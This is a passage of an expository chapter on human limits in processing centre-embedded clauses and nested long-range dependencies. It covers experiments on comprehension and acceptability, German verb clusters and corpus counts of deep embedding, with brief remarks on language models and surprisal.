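# Human limits on nested clauses and simultaneous long-range dependencies, and how neural networks compare

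## Nested clauses and how to count what is open at once

A centre-embedded clause has parts of the clause that contains it on both sides. In "The dog that the cat chased ran away", the words "that the cat chased" interrupt the main clause, "The dog ran away". English speakers read that sentence with little trouble, but most people fail to understand "The dog that the cat that the mouse bit chased ran away", which inserts a second clause into the first in the same way. Linguists and psychologists have studied this contrast since the late 1950s as evidence about the memory people use to follow a sentence. Since about 2016, researchers have also given similar sentences to neural networks trained on text to predict words, and have compared the networks' errors with people's.

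Lakretz, Dehaene and King (2020), in *What Limits Our Capacity to Process Nested Long-Range Dependencies in Sentence Comprehension?*, compare the difficult sentence with a much easier paraphrase: "The mouse bit the cat that chased the dog that ran away." Both versions use the same twelve words and describe the same events, so word order can explain the difference in difficulty, while vocabulary and length cannot. In the paraphrase, each clause after the first attaches to the right-hand end of what came before, which linguists call right-branching, so no clause is left to finish later.

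### Dependencies and relative clauses

A dependency is a grammatical link between two words, such as a subject and its verb. Moulton, in *Processing embedded clauses*, uses the term in a theory-neutral way, both for the relation between a verb and its subject or object and for the relation between a word like "who" and the position it fills in its clause. Readers and listeners meet words one at a time, and the two ends of a dependency may be some way apart. A dependency is open from when its first word arrives until its second does. After "The dog that", for example, the reader has a subject but not yet its verb, so the dependency between them is open.

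The embedded clauses in the examples so far are relative clauses, which modify a noun. They differ in the role that noun has inside the clause. In "the cat that chased the dog", "cat" is the subject of "chased", so this is a subject-extracted relative clause. In "the dog that the cat chased", "dog" is the object of "chased", so this is an object-extracted relative clause. Linguists call the empty place after "chased", where the object would usually go, a gap.

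The kind of relative clause and its position in the sentence can vary separately. In "The cat that chased the dog ran away", the relative clause is subject-extracted and centre-embedded, but the two nouns never both lack a verb at the same time. In "The dog that the cat chased ran away", the clause is object-extracted, and both nouns lack a verb until "chased". The hard sentence has two object-extracted clauses in the middle, while its easy paraphrase has two subject-extracted clauses at the end, so comparing them does not separate the effect of position from the effect of kind.

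Moulton pairs a hard sentence with an easy one that still contains a nested clause. The hard sentence is "The administrator who the intern who the nurse supervised bothered lost the medical reports". The easy one is, in essence, "The intern who the nurse supervised had bothered the administrator who lost the reports", which keeps one object-extracted clause in the middle of the main clause and moves the other material to the end.

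### Counting clauses and open dependencies

Authors count nesting differently, so the same label can refer to different sentence structures. Gibson (2025), in *Syntax*, applies "doubly-nested" to "The boy who the dog which the cat chased bit was upset", which has two relative clauses inside the main clause. Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020), in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, use "doubly nested sentences" for examples like "The boys that the father under the tree watches know the farmers", which has one relative clause and two subject-verb pairs.

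The safest number to use is the embedding depth, the number of clauses nested inside the main clause. A sentence of depth 1 has two subject-verb pairs, and a sentence of depth 2, also called doubly centre-embedded, has three. Clauses that follow at the right-hand end do not add to the depth, so the paraphrase about the mouse has depth 0 even though it also has three subject-verb pairs.

This agrees with the oldest formal definition, from Miller and Chomsky's *Finitary Models of Language Users* (1963). A sentence's degree of self-embedding is the largest number *m* for which some path down its tree diagram passes through *m* + 1 nodes with the same label, where each node after the first has material on both its left and its right within the previous one. When the label is "clause", the sentence about the dog and the cat has two such nodes and degree 1, and the one with the mouse has three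 and degree 2. Miller and Chomsky also warned against confusing this measure with the linguist Victor Yngve's "depth", which is the number of grammatical symbols a speaker has postponed while building a sentence from the top of the tree down. A left-branching phrase like "John's book's cover" adds to Yngve's number, but its degree of self-embedding is zero.

Depth describes the whole sentence. What a reader has to keep in mind changes from word to word, and for subject-verb dependencies the count runs as follows, with the subjects that still lack their verb in brackets:

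| Depth 1: word just read | Open subject-verb dependencies | Depth 2: word just read | Open subject-verb dependencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | The | 0 |
| dog | 1 (dog) | dog | 1 (dog) |
| that | 1 (dog) | that | 1 (dog) |
| the | 1 (dog) | the | 1 (dog) |
| cat | 2 (dog, cat) | cat | 2 (dog, cat) |
| chased | 1 (dog) | that | 2 (dog, cat) |
| ran | 0 | the | 2 (dog, cat) |
| away | 0 | mouse | 3 (dog, cat, mouse) |
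| | | bit | 2 (dog, cat) |
| | | chased | 1 (dog) |
| | | ran | 0 |
| | | away | 0 |

The verbs come in the reverse order of their subjects, so the first verb goes with "mouse", the last subject, and the last verb goes with "dog", the first subject. The number of subjects still without a verb peaks at three, right after "mouse". The three subjects come in a row, and the three verbs then follow with hardly anything between them.

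Counting the links between verbs and their objects raises the totals. In the depth-2 sentence, "bit" links to its subject "mouse" and its object "cat", "chased" links to its subject "cat" and its object "dog", and "ran" links only to its subject "dog". All five dependencies are open once the reader has reached "mouse". Moulton also counts five, by adding the two dependencies between relative pronouns and their gaps to the three subject-verb dependencies. The same method gives three for the depth-1 sentence.

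The counting method matters when comparing different kinds of embedded clause. In "The fact that the rumour that the PM resigned is false surprised her", the embedded clauses state what the fact and the rumour are. Neither noun is the object of a later verb, so the peak is three whichever method is used. Moulton reports that people find sentences of this type easier than those with two relative clauses, and counting only subjects and verbs does not explain the difference.

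### Long-range and short-range dependencies

A dependency is long-range if at least one other noun lies between its two words and short-range if none does, regardless of how many words separate them. The dependency between "boy" and "smiles" is short-range in "The boy gracefully smiles" and long-range in "The boy near the car smiles". The definition depends on nouns because they can interfere with the choice of verb form. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the singular "cabinet" sometimes leads people to say or accept "is". A noun that can interfere in this way is called an attractor.

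At depth 1, the dependency between "dog" and "ran" is long-range because "cat" lies between them, and the one between "cat" and "chased" is short-range. At depth 2, there are two long-range dependencies, "dog" with "ran" and "cat" with "chased", and one short-range dependency, "mouse" with "bit". Lakretz and colleagues count dependencies this way in their review of capacity limits. Their study of nested dependencies used sentences with two long-range dependencies but only one embedded clause, such as "The boy that the farmer near the fathers watches knows the daughters". The phrase "near the fathers" puts a noun between "farmer" and "watches" without adding a third subject-verb pair.

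Two long-range dependencies need not be open together. In "The boy near the cars says that the farmer near the fathers smiles", the first is complete at "says", before the second begins. Side by side, the five types look like this:

| Sentence | Embedding depth | Long-range subject-verb dependencies | Short-range subject-verb dependencies | Most subject-verb dependencies open at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
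| The mouse bit the cat that chased the dog that ran away | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| The boy near the cars says that the farmer near the fathers smiles | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| The dog that the cat chased ran away | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| The boy that the farmer near the fathers watches knows the daughters | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| The dog that the cat that the mouse bit chased ran away | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Going from the ordinary depth-1 sentence to the depth-2 sentence changes several things at once. The peak number of open subject-verb dependencies rises from two to three, or from three to five with objects included. The number of long-range dependencies rises from one to two, and the sentence grows from eight words to twelve. If people cope with the first sentence and fail on the second, any of these changes could be the cause. The sentence about the farmer and the fathers separates two of them. If the difficulty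 comes from having three subjects without verbs, this sentence should be about as manageable as any other of depth 1. If it comes from having two long-range dependencies open at once, the sentence should be hard even though it has only one embedded clause. Lakretz and colleagues built a set of test sentences on this pattern, called Long-Nested, and a matching set without the added phrase, called Short-Nested, and gave both to a neural network and to Italian speakers.

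### What a grammar allows and what people manage

Whether the doubly centre-embedded sentence is English at all depends on what one takes a grammar to describe. Miller and Chomsky separated a person's knowledge of a language from what the person does with it, and compared the case to arithmetic: someone may know the rules perfectly and still get many calculations wrong when doing them in the head. Their linguistic example is "That the fact that he left was unfortunate is obvious". Ordinary rules of English produce it, and English also offers "It is obvious that it was unfortunate that he left", which has the same content in a mainly right-branching order and is easier to follow. (They describe the first version as embedding a clause twice. That holds if the opening "that" belongs to the main clause. If it belongs to the embedded one, the main clause has nothing on the left, and the strict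 depth is 1.)

The chapter already uses "competence" and "performance" for the two sides of this distinction. Chomsky (1965) then defined competence as "the speaker-hearer's knowledge of his language" and performance as "the actual use of language in concrete situations". On this view, the rule that forms a relative clause can apply again inside its own output, and the rule itself sets no limit on how many times. The sentence with the mouse is grammatical, and the failure to understand it belongs to performance.

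Miller and Chomsky supported the distinction with a thought experiment about two devices. One stores the full grammar but has too little working memory to apply it to every sentence. An engineer has designed the other to handle exactly the sentences the first can manage, so the two behave identically. With extra memory, the first device can handle harder sentences without further instruction, whereas the second needs a redesign. Miller and Chomsky held that people are like the first device because people improve when they have memory aids. They presented this improvement as already known, and the argument depends heavily on it, since without it behaviour would give no reason to favour one device over the other.

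In the same chapter, Miller and Chomsky described a mechanical procedure that works for a large class of grammars. It takes a grammar and a number *m* and yields a finite device able to analyse sentences up to degree of self-embedding *m*. More memory allows a larger *m*, but no fixed amount suffices for every degree. Because human memory is finite, they concluded only that people must be unable to understand some self-embedded sentences. If that memory is also small, trouble with nesting should begin fairly early. Neither assumption implies that it begins at depth 2, which has to be tested by experiment.

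Gibson keeps a version of the distinction between grammatical sentences, which the rules generate, and acceptable sentences, which sound natural to speakers. "The boy who the dog bit was upset" is both. Adding "which the cat chased" after "dog" reuses the same components, and the result is grammatical but unacceptable. Gibson calls the independence of grammar from use a somewhat controversial working hypothesis. Many construction grammarians, who describe a language as a stock of learned pairings of form and meaning, hold that usage defines the language, so for them it would make little sense to call a sentence grammatical if nobody can use it. The brain evidence that Gibson cites does not settle the question for nested clauses, because it concerns sentences with implausible meanings, such as "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", rather than memory.

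### Language models and surprisal

The neural networks in these comparisons are language models, which assign a probability to each possible next word given the words before it. Multiplying the probabilities of the words in a sentence gives the probability of the whole sentence. A researcher can compare the model's probabilities for "watches" and "watch" after "The boy that the farmer near the fathers" to test whether the model still predicts a verb that agrees with the singular "farmer".

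Surprisal measures how unexpected a word is. It is the negative logarithm of the word's probability in its context. Base-2 logarithms give surprisal in bits, so a word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a probability of 1/1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. In Gibson's example, "goal" has a low surprisal after "Wayne Gretzky scored a", and "chicken" has a very high one.

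## How well people understand sentences with two embedded clauses

In 1964 Miller and Isard published the first experiment on how well people remember nested sentences. They compared recall of sentences with embedded clauses and their right-branching equivalents. Larkin and Burns (1977) report in *Sentence comprehension and memory for embedded structure* that recall fell sharply once a sentence had more than one embedded clause, and that such sentences also disappear from ordinary language at that point.

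In other experiments, people judged doubly centre-embedded sentences ungrammatical (Marks, 1968), could not easily memorise them (Foss and Cairns, 1970) and had trouble understanding them (Hamilton and Deese, 1971). *The language faculty that wasn't* (Christiansen and Chater, 2015) lists these results, along with Miller's finding that people read such sentences aloud with the intonation of a list of random words. It also cites similar difficulties in French, German, Spanish, Hebrew, Japanese and Korean.

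People can fail these tasks for different reasons. Someone may reject a sentence as ungrammatical but still work out what it means, or recall most of its words without knowing who did what to whom. But the same sentences cause trouble in every task, so the difficulty probably doesn't come from one way of testing. It is less clear how steeply the difficulty rises with depth. Miller and Isard found a sharp break between depth 1 and depth 2, and Larkin and Burns say that acceptability judgements, including Marks's, follow a similar pattern. The results of Foss and Cairns and of Hamilton and Deese, as Christiansen and Chater cite them, show that depth 2 is hard, but not whether the difficulty rises suddenly or steadily.

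### Pairing nouns with verbs

Larkin and Burns wanted to know how much of the difficulty comes from memory alone. Nested and right-branching sentences differ in grammar as well as memory load, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of memory. They therefore designed a task with the memory load of a nested sentence but none of its grammar. Students heard a list of items and then had to pair the first with the last, the second with the next to last, and so on inwards, in the same way that subjects pair with verbs in a nested sentence.

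Seventy-nine students at the University of Maryland took part, about sixteen to a group. One group heard lists of digits, another heard letters followed by digits, a third heard bare nouns followed by bare verbs, and a control group heard only nouns or only verbs. The lists had four, six, eight or ten items, corresponding to depths 1 to 4. Another group heard complete sentences and had to restate each one as a set of simple sentences. For "The wall that the tapestry that the curator viewed covered crumbled", the right answer is that the curator viewed the tapestry, the tapestry covered the wall, and the wall crumbled. The speaker recorded the sentences at a normal conversational rate and in an expressive voice, so flat delivery does not explain the results.

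Larkin and Burns counted the pairs each student matched correctly. They also calculated an efficiency score, the share of recalled items that the student paired correctly. A person who matched items at random would average one correct pair at every length.

| Depth | Pairs to find | Correct pairs, sentences | Efficiency, sentences | Efficiency, nouns and verbs | Efficiency, letters and digits | Efficiency, digits |
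|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.69 | .87 | .89 | .91 | .95 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.25 | .55 | .62 | .78 | .84 |
| 3 | 4 | 1.09 | .52 | .51 | .61 | .72 |
| 4 | 5 | 1.04 | .51 | .47 | .51 | .57 |

In sentences with one embedded clause (depth 1), the students found about 85% of the pairs. At depth 2 they found about 42%, compared with 33% expected from guessing, and by depth 4 they did hardly better than chance. Larkin and Burns thought it striking that students misinterpreted nearly 15% of the sentences even at depth 1. They suggested that in ordinary conversation people also rely on context, expectation and rhythm, and that these may be indispensable.

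Larkin and Burns mainly concluded that performance does not fail abruptly as depth increases. This fits the digits, where efficiency fell by .11, .12 and .15 at successive steps. It fits the sentences much less well, because their efficiency fell by .32 between depths 1 and 2, then by only .03 and .01. Larkin and Burns concede that a smooth decline is less obvious for words and sentences. They rely on a statistical test that found no reliable difference between the four materials in how scores fell with length. With about sixteen people in each group, such a test can easily miss a real difference. The sentence scores also had almost no room left to fall after depth 2. On their own, the sentence scores show the same break that Miller and Isard found.

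A more secure finding is that students were no worse at restating whole sentences than at pairing bare nouns and verbs, at any length. If nested grammar added a heavy burden beyond the memory load at depth 2, they should have scored lower on the sentences. In the short lists, students recalled nearly every item, and their errors came from pairing items wrongly because they had lost the order. Dividing one score by the other gives a rough estimate of four to four and a half nouns and verbs recalled per sentence at every depth, whether the sentence contained four or ten.

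Students did best on the outermost and innermost pairs and worst on those in between. In the sentence about the tapestry, the hardest pair would be "tapestry" and "covered". Readers also tend to fail to notice when the middle verb is missing, an effect described in its own section below.

### What makes depth 2 easier

People do slightly better when only one way of pairing the nouns and verbs makes sense. Larkin and Burns included neutral sentences, such as "The testimony that the sermon quoted distorted the lesson", in which the nouns and verbs can trade places and still make sense. In other sentences, like the one about the tapestry, some of the pairings would be odd. At depth 2, students joined about 0.58 more pairs correctly in the sentences with these restrictions. Since a third of the sentences had them, the averages work out at roughly 1.6 correct pairs out of three with help from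 meaning and 1.1 without it, which is barely above guessing. At the other depths, there was also an advantage, but it was too small to be reliable.

Larkin and Burns deliberately kept the restrictions weak, but there is some reason to doubt that stronger ones would help more. Fodor (2013), in *Pronouncing and comprehending center-embedded sentences*, repeats an example from earlier work with Lyn Frazier: "The snow the match the girl lit heated melted". Only one pairing of nouns and verbs is plausible, since girls light matches, matches heat snow and snow melts, yet the sentence is still very hard to understand. Christiansen and Chater also conclude from the older experiments that cues from meaning help only a little.

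Fodor attributes much of the difficulty to rhythm. Speakers divide a sentence into phrases, each usually with two or three stressed words, and there is evidence that silent readers do the same. In "The woman the man the girl loved met died", the natural place to pause is after "girl". This pause puts the three nouns in one group and the three verbs in another, but neither group is a grammatical unit. People commonly misread such sentences as two lists, as if the woman, the man and the girl all loved, met and died.

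Lengthening the outer parts of a sentence with two embedded clauses can make it easier to understand. "The elderly Frenchwoman that the man the girl loved met died last year" divides into "The elderly Frenchwoman", "that the man the girl loved met" and "died last year". Each group is a grammatical unit, and Fodor finds the sentence easier than the short version despite the extra words. Lengthening the middle makes the sentence harder. If "met" becomes "met on a Mediterranean cruise", the verb phrase is long enough to form its own group, and a reader is then likely to attach it in the wrong place.

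Much of this argument rests on Fodor's own sense of which sentences are hard, but one experiment supports it. Fodor and Nickels (2011) had people read doubly centre-embedded sentences aloud. In one type, a long subject ("The rusty old ceiling pipes") and a long ending ("continue to leak occasionally") surrounded short inner clauses about a plumber "my dad trained". The other type had a short subject ("The pipes"), a short ending ("burst") and longer inner phrases. Both types had the same total length. Participants rated the first type significantly easier to pronounce and understand, and expert judges rated its intonation as more appropriate. People's ratings of their own understanding may be higher than their scores on a test would be. But both types have two embedded clauses and the same three subjects whose verbs come later, so neither the depth of embedding nor the number of open subject-verb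 dependencies can explain the difference.

People also rate a doubly centre-embedded sentence as more acceptable when its innermost subject is "I", "we" or "you" than when it is a name, a description like "the nurse" or a third-person pronoun (Warren and Gibson 2002, as reported by Moulton). An example with "I" is "The student who the professor who I collaborated with had advised copied the article". Bader (2018), in *The Limited Role of Number of Nested Syntactic Dependencies*, tested German sentences with three embedded clauses. Replacing two of their noun phrases with "I" raised the average rating from 4.1 to 4.8 on a scale from 1 to 7, the level of sentences in the same study with only two embedded clauses and no such pronouns. The reason is open to dispute. "I" is easy to identify, but it is also short and usually unstressed, and Fodor points out that it therefore improves the rhythm.

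### Practice and the order of learning

Teaching people the construction has had modest effects. When Stolz (1967) explained the syntax of nested sentences to participants, their comprehension did not improve radically. When Freedle and Craun (1970) let people rehearse and use written aids, performance improved somewhat. Larkin and Burns, who describe both results, found no effect of practice over 60 trials in their own experiment, after discarding the first twelve. The improvement with written aids supports Miller and Chomsky's assumption that extra memory helps, but it is smaller than one would expect if people lacked only memory.

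Blaubergs and Braine (1974) trained people more thoroughly, teaching them the structure before asking questions about individual sentences. After this training, people did worse on nested sentences than on right-branching ones only when there were three or more "subject-object phrases", as Larkin and Burns call them. A sentence with two embedded clauses contains three such phrases if its main verb has an object, and two if it has none, as in "ran away". By this count, trained people did as well on nested sentences as on right-branching ones with one embedded clause, and also with two if the main verb had no object, but did worse with three. Doing equally well on both types doesn't mean that people understood every sentence, and Christiansen and Chater count this experiment among those in which training brought little improvement.

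Long experience may improve comprehension more than an hour in a laboratory does. Christiansen and Chater cite work by Wells and colleagues in which training improved adults' comprehension of sentences with one embedded relative clause, and a finding by Dąbrowska that people with more education understand complex nested sentences better. They argue that people learn to follow nested clauses from the sentences they encounter. However, people with more education also differ from others in many other ways, so the correlation alone cannot show that exposure to such sentences causes the better comprehension.

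Experiments with artificial grammars let researchers control more tightly what people have seen before. In *Under What Conditions Can Recursion Be Learned?* (2018), Poletiek, Conway and colleagues made up a small language of consonants in which certain letters had to pair with certain others, much as a singular noun has to go with a singular verb. The simplest strings had one pair, and more complex ones had a second pair inside the first and sometimes a third inside the second. Participants, who believed they were taking a memory test, saw 50 strings three times each, for four seconds at a time. One group saw the strings in order of complexity, from one pair to three, and the other saw the same strings in random order. Both groups then judged whether new strings followed the rules, and half of the new strings did.

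The first test of nested strings had only 16 participants. Those who began with simple strings classified 63% correctly and the others 52%, which was no better than guessing. With 100 participants recruited online, the gap narrowed to 56% against 51% but remained reliable. Another experiment, with 54 students, used pairs of varying length so that long strings were not always deeply nested. Students who saw the strings in order of depth scored 63%, those who saw them in order of length 52%, and those who saw them in random order 45%. When Poletiek and colleagues presented syllables one at a time to 43 students, as in speech, the three groups ranked in the same order (65%, 61% and 54%), but the overall effect of training order was not statistically significant.

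Starting with simple material therefore helps people learn a nested pattern, and gradually adding structure seems to matter more than gradually adding length. But the experiments offer little sign that starting simple helps people handle deeper nesting. In the sample of 100, those who started small got 65% of the simple strings right, 53% of the strings at depth 1 and 50% at depth 2, so they were guessing at depth 2. The strings stayed on the screen until the participant answered, so forgetting the letters cannot explain the failure. Most people had not learned the rule well enough to apply it inside another pair. However, across the last two experiments, six of the 33 people who saw the strings in order of depth scored above 80%.

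### Whether three dependencies are the ceiling

The sentence about the dog, the cat and the mouse has three open subject-verb dependencies, which suggests that people can manage two but not three. Researchers can test this in German and Dutch, where several verbs can come together at the end of a clause. To say that Arnim let Wolfgang help the teacher collect the marbles, a German speaker can put all the people first and end with the verbs "collect", "help" and "let". The last verb goes with the first person mentioned, so the dependencies nest as they do in English relative clauses. Dutch speakers use the opposite order, "let", "help" and "collect", so the first verb goes with the first person, the second with the second, and the dependencies cross.

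Bach, Brown and Marslen-Wilson (1986) asked German and Dutch speakers to rate sentences with one to four verbs of this kind. According to Bader, a second verb lowered the ratings only slightly. A third lowered them by about three points on a scale from 1 to 10, and a fourth by about two more. Two crossed dependencies had no significant advantage over two nested ones, but three or four had a small advantage. The difference averaged about 0.4 points, so the number of verbs mattered far more than whether the dependencies crossed or nested.

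De Vries, Christiansen and Petersson (2011) concluded from these ratings and the evidence on doubly centre-embedded relative clauses that people have difficulty understanding and producing any sentence with three or more nested or crossed dependencies. They attributed this to limits on human memory. A common cause is attractive because the two sets of evidence come from different constructions and languages. But each set is complicated by another change that comes with the third dependency, which adds an embedded clause in the English sentences and lengthens the string of verbs in the German and Dutch ones.

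Bader separated these by spreading dependencies over two clauses. The first experiment used German sentences that began "I know that". In one type, a single clause ended in three verbs, as in "that Moritz the gardener the customer wait let saw", which means that Moritz saw the gardener letting the customer wait. This has three nested dependencies. In the other type, a relative clause interrupted the clause around it, and each clause ended in two verbs, as in "that Moritz the gardener, who the customer wait let, work saw". After "customer", four words still have to be matched with verbs. The customer goes with "wait", "who" with "let", the gardener with "work" and Moritz with "saw".

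Sixty-four students at Frankfurt rated the sentences from 1 to 7. The type with three dependencies averaged 3.8, against 6.0 for a version that expressed the same meaning with a clause moved to the end. The type with four averaged 5.9, which was not significantly different from the 5.6 for control sentences that never had more than two nested dependencies. If the limit were three dependencies, the type with four should have been rated lower than the type with three. Bader had also removed some complications in the 1986 sentences, such as an extra noun phrase and uncertainty about verb forms, so those cannot have caused the low rating for three verbs in a row.

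Two more experiments, each with 40 students, kept the number of nested dependencies at four but varied how many clauses they belonged to. The table gives the ratings from all three experiments. Dependencies are counted as Bader counts them, and depth is measured within the clause after "I know that" where there is one.

| German sentence type | Embedding depth | Nested dependencies | Rating | Control |
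|---|---|---|---|---|
| One clause ending in three verbs | 0 | 3 | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| Two clauses, two verbs each (first experiment) | 1 | 4 | 5.9 | 5.6 |
| Two clauses, two verbs each (second experiment) | 1 | 4 | 5.3 | 5.4 |
| Three clauses, one of them with two verbs | 2 | 4 | 4.6 | 5.3 |
| Four clauses, one verb each, full nouns | 3 | 4 | 4.1 | 5.1 (average for both types) |
| Four clauses, one verb each, two pronouns | 3 | 4 | 4.8 | 5.1 (average for both types) |

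The second experiment compared two versions of a sentence about Moritz trying to spread a rumour. In the first, the rumour was that the architect let the gardener wait and had breakfast instead, and in the second, it was that the architect, while the gardener waited, had breakfast. In both, the part about Moritz was completed only after the architect's clause had ended. The two versions have the same number of dependencies, but the second has one more nested clause, and people rated it 0.7 points lower. Distance cannot explain the difference, since the extra phrase in the first version put the outer verbs further from their nouns, which should have made that version harder.

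These results refute the rule as De Vries and colleagues worded it. The first experiment is still consistent with a narrower rule, that difficulty depends on how many clauses still lack their main verb. Under that rule, the sentence about the gardener has a load of two, the same as "The dog that the cat chased ran away", because only Moritz and "who" are subjects of tensed verbs. The gardener and the customer go with infinitives, which belong to the same two clauses. Bader reaches a similar view and finds that the number of verbs a reader still has to expect, one for each unfinished clause, predicts the ratings better than the number of dependencies.

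Three is not a ceiling under the narrower rule either. Ratings fell from 5.3 at depth 1 to 4.6 at depth 2 and 4.1 at depth 3, which is still just above the midpoint of the scale. The depth 3 comparison is between experiments that used different sentences, so the exact size of each drop deserves little weight, but ratings do not appear to collapse. Bader concludes that a fixed number of storage places cannot explain the limit and that several factors add up to produce it.

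The contrast between this gradual decline and the sharp break in the English experiments may have several causes. Bader's participants judged sentences on a written questionnaire, with the whole sentence in front of them, and never had to show that they knew who did what. Larkin and Burns played each sentence once and checked every pair. German speakers also regularly encounter clauses with the verb at the end. In addition, the outermost embedded clause in the German sentences of depths 2 and 3 stated the content of a rumour or a claim, and such clauses are easier than relative clauses in this position. None of the three experiments included the German counterpart of the sentence about the dog, the cat and the mouse, in which the only embedded clauses are two object-extracted relative clauses, one inside the other.

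The three-verb sentences scored as badly as anything in the study, even though they contained no nested clause. The number of verbs alone doesn't explain this, because German speakers cope with up to five in a row when only one brings nouns of its own and the rest are auxiliaries, as in "could have been made better". Bader proposes that the difficulty comes from combining verbs that each have their own subject or object. Under this proposal, joining two such verbs, like "wait" and "let", produces a compound whose participants the reader has to work out on the spot, and the difficult step is combining a third verb, like "saw", with that compound. The proposal fits the ratings, but Bader devised it for German verb strings, and it doesn't cover English relative clauses.

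Written text shows the same division. In a large collection of German web pages, Bader found no string of three verbs in which each verb had its own nouns. Sentences with three or four nested dependencies spread over two clauses were rare but did occur. One described missionaries who realised that they first had to get to know the culture of the country they intended to convert.

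## How often nested clauses occur in writing and speech

English writers often put one clause in the middle of another, which is called centre embedding, but they so rarely add a second level that linguists once believed nobody did. Reich (1969) proposed a theory of grammar that allowed one level and ruled out a second. Reich and Dell (1977) knew of only one attested English example of a second level, from unscripted speech. Sampson (1996), in *From central embedding to empirical linguistics*, recalls that linguists from very different schools agreed about the facts and disagreed only about the explanation. Miller and Chomsky attributed the rarity to processing limits, while the sociolinguist William Labov thought that sentences this specific and complex would be extremely rare for purely statistical reasons.

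At a seminar in Switzerland, Sampson told the audience that people do not produce sentences with one nested clause inside another and could not easily understand them. Anne De Roeck then asked whether "sentences that people you know produce are easier to understand". Sampson was well into a reply before noticing that the question had this structure, and began to doubt the claim.

De Roeck, Sampson and four colleagues published a collection of real examples of centre-embedding in 1982 as *A myth about centre-embedding*. According to Sampson, the paper argued against a fixed limit, and some of its examples had more than two levels. *On the Distribution of Deep Clausal Embeddings* (Blasi, Cotterell and colleagues, 2019) instead describes it as proposing a limit of two levels. Sampson admits that the collection was unbalanced, since over half of it came from a single book and most of the rest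 from a serious German-language newspaper, the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung*.

Part of the trouble was that linguists had used the same name for different claims, of which De Roeck and colleagues distinguished four. The strongest rules out any phrase in the middle of a phrase that is itself in the middle of another, whatever kinds of phrase they are. The weakest rules out only a construction directly inside another of the same kind, such as a relative clause in the middle of a relative clause. Many of the real examples broke even the weakest version.

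Sampson later found examples in more ordinary places. A 1961 article in the *News of the World*, a mass-market British Sunday paper, mentions a widow "whose pension, for which her husband paid, is wiped out". Others came from a children's adventure story, a weak student's essay and a marble inscription of 1693 in Pisa. Sampson also recorded every case noticed during one month of reading in 1993, and found seven. At an estimated 50,000 to 100,000 words a day, that is one in every 250,000 to 500,000 words. The true rate may be higher, since Sampson had missed the example in De Roeck's question and could have missed others.

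### Karlsson's survey of seven languages

In the fullest survey, *Constraints on multiple center-embedding of clauses*, Karlsson (2007) analysed 119 genuine examples from English, Finnish, French, German, Latin, Swedish and Danish. He took them from text corpora, historical texts annotated by hand, and lists that earlier scholars had compiled (Levinson, 2013, *Recursion in pragmatics*).

Levinson also reports Karlsson's figures for the Brown corpus, a million-word sample of American writing. In that corpus, 57% of clauses contain an embedded clause. Of the embedded clauses, 76% come at the end of the containing clause, 13% at the start and 11% in the middle, so nesting at depth 1 is less common than the alternatives but still ordinary. Across all seven languages, Karlsson had more than a hundred examples of depth 2. Karlsson found no examples of depth 3 in the corpora, and thirteen in the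 whole of Western literature once the historical material was included. In speech, Karlsson found three examples of depth 2 and nothing deeper.

Karlsson concluded that multiple centre embedding reaches at most three levels in writing and is practically absent from speech. Karlsson says it arose with written language, in the long, carefully built sentences of Aristotle, Cicero and Livy. This fits the idea of a memory limit, since writers can revise and readers can look back, but also the idea that nesting is a literary habit that some cultures happened to acquire.

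People seem to avoid double centre embedding more than English's preference for putting clauses at the end would predict, though Sampson was unsure whether they do. The Brown figures give a rough estimate of what that preference predicts. If 57% of clauses contain another and 11% of those embeddings are in the middle, about 6% of clauses have a clause in the middle. If embedded clauses were as likely as main clauses to have one, 6% of 6% of sentences would reach depth 2, or about one in 250. Davis and Kluender, in *Referential and lexical-semantic factors in center-embedding*, cite Karlsson for an actual English rate of one in 5,000, which is twenty times lower. Sampson's month of reading implies a lower rate still. Embedded clauses tend to be short, which leaves less room for another clause inside, but length alone probably doesn't explain a twentyfold difference.

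The observed maximum depth of three may therefore reflect rarity rather than a fixed limit. Depth 2 is roughly 300 times rarer than depth 1. If depth 3 were rarer by the same factor, it would appear once in about 1.5 million sentences, or some 30 million words, and a search of the Brown corpus would find none whether or not a limit existed. Thirteen examples from centuries of literature show that depth 3 is possible, and the lack of any at depth 4 means only that such sentences are very rare, if they exist at all.

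*Self-embedding and complexity in oral registers* (Verhoeven and Lehmann, 2018) reports more embedding of phrases and clauses inside others of the same kind in public speech than in private conversation, based on corpora of spoken German. People nest much more deeply across turns of a conversation than inside a sentence. In one of Levinson's examples, a customer asks for a bottle of beer, the seller asks whether the customer is 21, the customer says no, and the seller then says no to the original request. The question about age and its answer sit between the request and its answer, just as one subject and verb sit inside another in a nested sentence. Levinson says that two levels of this nesting are routine in conversation and that it reaches at least six.

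Levinson argues that this casts doubt on short-term memory explanations of the limit on nesting in sentences. The comparison is loose, because the hearer has already understood each question as a complete sentence and two people are keeping track of what remains unanswered. Still, if people were generally unable to keep three nested things open at once, these conversations would be impossible, so any memory limit must be more specific to how people process sentences.

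### What people write at depth 2

Most experiments on double centre embedding use sentences with two object-extracted relative clauses, such as "The rat the cat the dog chased killed ate the malt". Karlsson found no examples of this type. Typical examples of centre embedding, at any depth, have a relative clause that identifies the subject of the clause around it. A clause can sit in the middle of another of the same kind only if both modify nouns, as relative clauses and "that" clauses after nouns like "fact" do.

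English does contain object relatives nested inside other object relatives, though. Davis and Kluender have collected English examples of double centre embedding, such as "Something which every child you've met has taken for granted is seen as strange". "Something" is the object of "has taken" and "child" is the object of "met", so both relative clauses are object-extracted and one is inside the other. De Roeck's question has the same structure, although De Roeck made it up to trick Sampson. The innermost subject in both sentences is "you". Pronouns of this kind raise acceptability ratings, and Karlsson found that writers prefer pronouns as subjects in that position.

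Davis and Kluender describe a pattern that many of their examples share. The outermost subject is usually definite, such as "the chances" or "the things", and the middle subject is often a general term like "people" or "every child". The innermost clause either has a pronoun as its subject or is a subject-extracted relative clause, which has no separate subject. The writer is commenting on something to do with a class of people, and the innermost clause specifies which people. A sentence that introduces a particular dog, cat and mouse in a row does not follow this pattern. Most of the sentences in corpus counts for depth 2 are therefore easier than those used in the laboratory, and the laboratory type is rarer than even those counts suggest.

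### Blasi and colleagues' search for a hard limit

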